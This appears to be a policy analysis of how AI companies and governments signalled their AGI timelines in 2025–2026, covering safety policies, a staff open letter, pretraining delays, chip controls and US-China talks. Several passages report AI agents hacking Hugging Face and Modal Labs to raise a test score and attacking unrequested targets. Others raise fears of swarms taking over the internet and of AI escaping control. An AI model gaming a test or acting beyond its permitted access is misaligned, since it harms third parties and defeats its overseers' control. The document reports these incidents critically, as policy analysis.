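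Companies know how much of their new computing capacity they have already sold and how they expect to use the rest, but they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell. A rival can see the construction sites and chip orders without knowing the reasons for them, so it may mistake an expansion to serve existing customers for a bet that AGI is near, and speed up in response.

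## The conduct of AI companies

Founders' emails, safety policies and the timing of releases sometimes show a company's reasons for building, which are not evident from the construction itself. Companies write most of their public documents with an audience in mind, so actions that require sacrifice are usually better evidence of what they believe.

### Fear of who gets there first

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, also raised the idea of a "Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI launched in December 2015.

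Within two years, the founders also feared one another. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit version of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". But they objected that the structure Musk wanted could make Musk the dictator. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he set up xAI and signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

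Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains their reasoning with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

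The early emails show that AGI did not have to seem close for people to fear a rival, since few people in 2015 expected it soon. Altman was also seeking money from a donor known to worry about Google, and may have chosen his argument to appeal to that donor. Compton's warning about a German bomb similarly helped the case for his own project. Whatever the founders believed, each attempt to stop someone else from winning added another competitor to the race.

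### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, says the company is concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

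A rival could plausibly meet that trigger under the forecasts of late 2026. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the rival was careful enough and whether it was ahead. The clause also suits a race with one clear leader. If three companies are a few months apart, they all reach the two-year mark at about the same time, and each can say it is as close to AGI as the others.

OpenAI has not publicly invoked the Charter clause, and at the end of November 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic and Google. By then, Altman and Brockman were proposing limits on every developer, which would not require OpenAI to stand aside for anyone. The promise suffers from the commitment problem because no outside body enforces the Charter and OpenAI would have to stand aside when winning would be worth most.

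### Months of testing, then days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of safety work. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, including less than a week to examine o3 before its planned release. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Brundage based his warning about cutting corners partly on such shortened testing times.

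Better methods could explain some of the change. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. A model that differs only a little from its predecessor may also need fewer new tests, and companies now release such models often. A week of automated tests could cover more than a month of manual ones, so calendar time is a crude measure of care. But automation does less to replace outside experts who need weeks to work out what a new model can do, and the testers said those experts were getting less time.

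Testers described deadlines set by the launch date. If better methods were the whole explanation, companies would have given testers a model early and waited for their results before releasing it. The deadlines suggest that companies were rushing, though not necessarily because they thought AGI was near. Fear of losing customers or investors would also have made them rush. In early 2025, Anthropic was hurrying to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet as competitors hurried to release their own models, and it was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

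### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023, the leading companies have published policies setting out what safeguards they will add as their models become more dangerous. Several allow exceptions if a rival does not add similar safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

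Anthropic had a similar exception in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A footnote said that if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk would be small. This is close to the cancellation in Tan's model, where a developer ignores a danger that it expects its rival to create anyway. If several companies had such exceptions, one company's mistaken belief that another had relaxed its safeguards could lead them all to relax theirs, much as a mistake ended the truce between North and South.

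The original version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, went further than most by committing the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The third version, from February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

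The company gave three main reasons:

- Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a dangerous threshold.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so government had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped.
- One company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training while competitors continued. Like his remark, the second and third reasons concern what rivals and governments were doing, and they fit the idea that a closer race makes unconditional promises harder to keep. The first reason concerns the limits of testing, which would have been a problem even for a company with no rivals.

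### Models held back

Companies also withheld models long before AGI looked close. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator that now looks primitive, for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then released it in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown the public what such systems could do.

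Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 in response to a much more concrete danger. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The company gave up sales as a result, at least for a time. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

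Restricting a model's release slows the spread of its capabilities more than it slows the race. The company can still use the model to write code and run experiments, and may then pull further ahead of rivals who can't see or buy it. It may also have commercial motives, because calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. In June, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The danger was therefore at least partly real, even if Anthropic also benefited from the publicity.

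OpenAI slowed AI development more directly when it paused its own model training after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The company disclosed on 21 July that the agents had been trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test and had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the pause. Because the pause followed an accident, it is evidence of caution about a known fault and only indirect evidence about AGI timelines.

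### What the July letter asked for

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints the letter, which had 1,224 signatures when he wrote, in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers stated that AI research might soon be automated, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down did not exist.

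The signers asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to set the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the request was narrower than many headlines implied. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise described the request as one for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

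This allowed people with very different views to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the wording was so vague that readers could think it referred to hacking when signers had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that it was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was necessary to get so many signatures.

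The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of support for slowing down, but it is better evidence that people inside the companies took rapid automation seriously. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called it urgent to prepare because many experts thought an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. In his case, the belief that AGI was near pushed him towards restraint.

Only about 4% of staff at the three largest groups of signers had put their names to the letter by the evening it came out, according to a count that used LinkedIn for the size of each company:

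| Company | Signers | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Senior people were much more likely to sign than these percentages suggest. Signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, though xAI was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Companies risked little by endorsing the letter, because it was not binding and left the next step to the government.

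### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei published four long essays in 2026, and his proposals became stronger with nearly every one. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) criticised people who had called for "extreme actions" in 2023 and 2024 without enough evidence to justify them. By June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety work were no longer enough. It called for mandatory outside tests of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release, similar to aviation regulators' power over aircraft. Amodei pointed to Mythos Preview as the clearest sign that the risks had arrived. He wrote that more drastic measures might be needed soon, but he did not want to go further than the evidence supported.

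Three months later, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He warned other companies not to treat the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, since milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

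He also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, so studying them to learn how to align later systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers had models with the relevant faults to study and could make use of an extra year or two. On this view, a delay of a given length is more valuable when AGI is near, which was also part of the case for a slow takeoff.

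Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. Anthropic committed to doing this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify it.

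*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Altman agreed with Amodei, while Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) added that slowing down would be harder than agreeing to do so.

The differences became clearer on 30 November, when several companies published proposals or endorsements. Amodei outlined a law requiring risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside each laboratory. It would also make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, instead wanted to limit how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary in *Top AI builders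 are telling us plainly* (2026), developers would have to prove their safeguards work before passing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global agreement that people must always control AI.

The leaders agreed that someone should restrain the race, but they did not agree on how. Amodei's waiting period limits speed, while OpenAI's thresholds limit capability, so a company could comply with one and break the other. OpenAI also continued to praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

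### Why companies want a law

When the September essay appeared, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reported the challenge approvingly. Sacks was right that no law forces a company to train its next model. But the July signers argued that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, because its rivals would continue.

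The waiting periods give a rough idea of the cost. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. For now, Anthropic will wait only 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI could escape Anthropic's control after six more generations of models:

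| Wait for each new model | Total delay over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 540 days |

These totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep using older models while they wait. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six waits of 14 days could use up nearly all of that lead, and waits of 60 to 90 days would leave it far behind. If every American company had to wait, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

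The law would still not apply to China. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so even his preferred wait could use up the American lead over six generations. This partly explains why Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a domestic slowdown is not enough. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, then resume slowly if China was determined to race. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

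Companies also have legal reasons to involve the government. Competitors that privately agree to develop their products more slowly may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to limit competition. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this concern when he signed the July letter. A law could also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and authorize someone to check that the others were keeping it.

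Häggström thinks Anthropic should not make the longer wait depend on what its rivals do. If a company is on course to destroy the world, he argues, it should take any chance to delay that outcome, whether or not others do the same. He supports "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). The disagreement depends partly on how far rivals would follow, and the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues differ on this. If a stop by Anthropic also persuaded the public and the government to act, it could achieve more than is possible in either model.

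### What changed after the calls

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which he said that Anthropic first wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for the model's weights. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

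*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Delaying internal deployment affects the race more than delaying release, because a model speeds up research only once researchers can use it.

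These steps are small compared with the acceleration that prompted them. If METR's central estimate is right and Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier pace, the company would still make more progress in a year with a six-week halt than in a year at the earlier pace. The halt also allowed the company to keep improving models it had already pretrained.

There is little other evidence of a slowdown. VandeHei and Allen report no comparable delay at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and companies continued to release new models through the autumn. The big technology companies' spending plans in October were still well above their January plans. Much of that money pays for buildings and chips ordered long before September, so spending could not have fallen quickly even if executives had changed their minds. Eleven weeks after the first essay, it had not led to any new law.

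Staff opinion may have moved further than company policy. VandeHei and Allen recount an earlier Axios report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei's essay confirmed part of that report. Outsiders cannot tell how many employees held these views, but researchers are scarce, so managers have a reason to listen to them.

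### Self-interest and other explanations

Critics attribute the calls to self-interest. Sacks described Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but start-ups and businesses that build many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to close.

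The argument is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest models. Amodei's June proposal covered models above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most start-ups if the threshold stayed high. But it might be lowered. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and regulating those would bring back the problem Sacks describes.

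The charge of regulatory capture is less persuasive about the waiting period than about Amodei's other proposals. The waiting period would restrict the developer of a much stronger model, which has the most to gain from using that model in its research. A company far behind the frontier would rarely have to wait. Audits, by contrast, could protect established companies.

Supporters of regulation have also criticised the companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed in September that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company had just had two profitable quarters, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) also favoured regulation, but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.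 On the right, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

The leading company may want to freeze the race while it is ahead, but a company that is behind may want a slowdown so it can catch up. Commercial interest can therefore explain both Amodei's support and Musk's, but it is hard to test an explanation that fits every position. It explains the employees' support less well, because many of them own shares in their companies that a slowdown could make less valuable. Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at three times the rate of OpenAI's. This could reflect Anthropic's interest, as the leader, in slowing others, or it could be that its staff joined because they worried about safety.

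Costly actions are better evidence than endorsements. Anthropic delayed its next model just as it went public, and its shares had fallen below their offering price the week before the announcement. The Straits Times notes that investors were pressing AI companies to release models, and treats the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of that pressure. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise could have had many causes, but it suggests that a reputation for safety may also be worth money.

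Companies also have sincere reasons for caution that don't depend on AGI being near. Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face incident showed dangers that companies would have had to address even if AGI were 20 years away. Better tests and closer monitoring may also have revealed faults that earlier methods would have missed, making developers more cautious without changing their timelines. Amodei's essays combine these reasons with the speed of progress, and all of them grew stronger in the same few months of 2026. But his argument for slowing the use of AI in AI research depends specifically on the fear that self-improvement is close. An accident alone would more likely lead a company to repair its test environments, as OpenAI had to do in July.

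January will be a harder test. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. If it did so while OpenAI or Google was catching up, the extension would be difficult to explain as a way of protecting a commercial lead.

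## The conduct of governments

The companies that called in 2026 for a slower pace wanted governments to enforce it. Governments rarely say when they expect AGI, so outsiders have to infer it from their actions. A government that expected AGI within two years would have reason to hoard chips, guard its laboratories and agree on emergency procedures with its rivals at once. One that expected a 20-year technological contest would care more about exports, factories and self-sufficiency, though officials in either government might call it a race.

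### Chip controls and the American action plan

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few officials then expected AGI within a few years. The controls grew out of older worries about China's army and chip industry, and later administrations kept the basic policy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) compared Trump's approach to Biden's and described the fear that a decisive Chinese advantage in AI would end American economic and military dominance. A government can fear this without expecting AGI by any particular date.

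*Winning the Race*, the AI action plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025, called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power supplies, and exports of American AI to allies. It treated the race largely as a contest over whose technology the world would use, and that contest matters whether or not AGI is close.

The most direct official proposal for an AGI race came in November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues opposed such a programme because it could provoke Chinese retaliation, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. In practice, the United States left frontier development to private companies.

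In December 2025, Trump announced that the government would allow Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China. Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the decision "nuts". An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the critics' case depended on superintelligence being imminent, and that otherwise strict controls might achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

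Chip controls may work better over a short period than a long one. If AGI is 15 years away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and American companies lose sales in the meantime. If AGI is two years away, China has to train its models on the chips it can get now. The Brookings analysis assumed that AI progress had plateaued, but progress accelerated in 2026, so by the analysis's own reasoning the case for controls is now stronger.

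Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for tighter controls on these grounds. It proposes closing loopholes in the chip rules and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). These steps might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but the opportunity might not last. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict.

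The paper came out while Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Secretary of State Marco Rubio afterwards acknowledged that Trump had allowed some chip sales, but said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. American policy loosened around the time that some prominent forecasters were moving their estimates for AGI later, and tightened after they had moved them earlier. The timing may be a coincidence, since Nvidia had wanted the H200 sales for commercial reasons and the November restrictions followed spying allegations involving its former chief executive.

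### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that regulators had 60 days to write a legal definition.

Trump's stated reason for the new term was that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), so the change does not necessarily show that the government expects superintelligence soon. The official term also covers ordinary AI, including systems far less capable than the best humans. This could make American intentions harder to read, because a foreign analyst who learns of a "super intelligence" programme at the Pentagon may not know whether it involves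 a document-search tool or an attempt to surpass human scientists.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Two weeks later, he compared fears of human extinction to "hoaxes" and refused to slow down because America was "leading China by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

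In terms of RAND's two-country model, Trump was describing a large first-mover advantage and little shared harm from a catastrophe. If he also thinks that faster AI development helps the economy in the meantime, he has a reason to accelerate whether AGI is near or far. Shorter timelines would change his policy only if they changed one of these other beliefs, for example by making a catastrophe seem more likely.

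### Whether China is racing to AGI

Several Chinese companies say they are aiming for AGI or beyond. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in the post *Trump on superintelligence* that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In 2025, Alibaba announced superintelligence as a goal. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told NBC News (*China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025) that Alibaba was in reality selling cloud services.

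According to the post, these companies seem to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In a China Daily interview, reprinted in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, the interviewee similarly distinguishes AGI, a tool with broad uses, from superintelligence, a "life-like entity" that people might be unable to understand or control. A government that expects AI to be only a useful tool has less to fear from coming second in the race.

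China's leaders have put more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. The government's AI+ programme promotes it in industry and public services. The introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese political economist Di, contrasts this pragmatic approach with an almost religious pursuit of superintelligence in the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, likewise sees China as pursuing long-term development. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, traces the policy to a much older Chinese tradition of treating science as a way to build the state.

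China may also emphasise adoption because it lacks the chips for anything more ambitious. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributes China's strategy to "choice or necessity" and calls the Chinese argument for it self-serving. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If China is holding back mainly because it is short of chips, a better supply could end its restraint.

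How China responds when it can buy better chips is useful evidence of how soon its government expects AGI. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. A government that expected AGI to decide the contest within two years would probably want every H200 it could get. The low number of orders fits better with a plan for long-term independence.

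This evidence has weaknesses too. Bessent was defending American policy, and a government might avoid American chips because it fears the United States will cut off the supply. Chinese companies may also disagree with their government. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company said access to the restricted chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference.

China's policy of wide adoption does not rule out an interest in military advantage. Anthropic reports that China's army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Chinese leaders are competing hard in AI without organising the country around reaching AGI by a particular date.

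### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning of an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs's summary, it said that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

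Specialists were unsure whether the article marked a change of policy. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and the article did not call for slowing down. The wording is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers read the phrase as a looser "burst" of intelligence rather than a rapid cycle of self-improvement.

The *Qiushi* article is better evidence that Chinese officials can openly discuss the danger than that they think it is near. Someone can believe that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic and not expect one until 2050. The campaign for AI adoption also continued after the warning. Ten days later, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) praised AI as a new engine for China's development, with examples such as factory robots and driverless mining trucks.

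Still, the warning matters for negotiation. If Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, they give more weight to a shared catastrophe than American opponents of a slowdown suppose, and a deal becomes more plausible. Those opponents often assume that China would never agree to slow down. Xi regularly stresses human control of AI. In July, he told a conference in Shanghai that "human wisdom and international consensus" should always guide AI, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026).

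### Slowing down as a form of containment

Many Chinese commentators distrust American proposals to slow AI. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), reprinted from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes several who think American advocates and opponents of a slowdown share the aim of keeping China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

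The accusation has some basis, because Amodei's September essay combined a slower pace at home with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. To Beijing, this could look like a plan to slow down while holding China back. But Ma's prediction was too strong, since Anthropic later postponed its own pretraining.

Chinese officials and experts also have an interest in playing down the danger if a slowdown would preserve an American lead. The article cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This helps explain why Beijing might refuse to stop when it thinks it has nearly caught up. It doesn't show that China could overtake the United States during a pause, because the gap in computing power or unreleased models could be larger than the gap on benchmarks.

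### What Trump and Xi agreed

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure what the new channels would achieve.

By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next U.S.-China summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the summit, in Washington, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained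 which incidents would qualify or what each country would have to tell the other.

The U.S. and Chinese governments differed even on what to call artificial intelligence. The White House said that both had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

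Their accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differed more. The American version comes from Trump's remarks to reporters the next day and from Bessent's interview, reported by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official record appears in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

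| Subject | American accounts | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump said the two leaders agreed to "do some joint guardrails" | No mention |
| Military AI | Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | No mention |
| Human control | Bessent discussed it for military uses | Xi wanted AI in general to be "always under human control" |
| Cooperation on AI | Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead | Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence" |

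In the Chinese record, human control is Xi's position, and the only new commitment by both leaders is an action plan for the relationship as a whole. This does not contradict Bessent, because such records often leave things out. But when only one side describes an agreement, the other has publicly committed to little that it could break.

Bessent's version is also vague about what the agreement covers. He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" military operations. A rule limited to major operations would let an army automate much of what it does, including the smaller clashes that Brundage feared could escalate into a flash war. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

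Neither side reported any limit on training, computing power or the use of AI in AI research. Human control over weapons would not slow the race to AGI, since a company could automate all its research while soldiers still approved every strike. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The leaders still disagreed in public about wider rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. But in eight weeks he had moved from dismissing the danger as a hoax to speaking of guardrails with China. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could start by agreeing on which incidents the new channel covers.

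### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Most governments can't win a race to AGI, so they gain less from speed and have more reason to ask others for restraint. On 30 November 2026, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He based this call partly on timing, warning that AI might soon reach a tipping point and improve itself without human direction.

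Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, it is a better place to seek limits on frontier AI than a group of concerned countries without frontier developers.

Britain has expertise and can bring governments together, but it can't make either leading state comply. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. That order might avoid driving companies abroad, but it delays the rules that Britain could impose on its own.

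The timetable could also be a problem, because some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, when Britain would be negotiating. If they are right, governments may still be discussing principles when they need inspectors. But a modest compact could become the basis for stricter rules if AGI takes ten years.

### Planning without knowing the date

RAND has proposed a way to prepare for both possibilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would pay now to keep several responses available later. The government would:

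- invest in AI safety and prepare society for disruption;
- develop ways to monitor AI systems and computing power at home and abroad, and to verify possible agreements;
- adapt its security institutions to AI;
- help officials, companies and citizens respond, including with emergency plans.

These measures matter because some responses take years to prepare. Suppose a reliable system for monitoring AI chips takes three years to build. A government that waits until AGI looks two years away will finish too late, while one that starts now will have the system in time if AGI is at least three years away. If it never needs the system, it loses only the money it spent.

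The government's eventual choice of response should depend on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with advanced AI, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether controls can suppress a rival's programme. For example, a verified global halt looks better if danger is close and restraint is feasible, while the case for rapid development is stronger if danger is distant. RAND also considers joint development with China, American dominance, and protected settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed.

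A government can prepare without settling on a forecast, because the date of AGI is only part of one of these uncertainties. But the strategy works less well on very short timelines. If AGI is a year away, a three-year monitoring project will finish too late to help, and the government has to choose from the options it already has. Racing at full speed in the meantime can also remove options by making rivals less willing to negotiate.

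Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles what RAND calls acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety along the way. He compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes or seatbelts. Clark's company was asking for such safety measures at the time, but Trump's words about brakes support the description.

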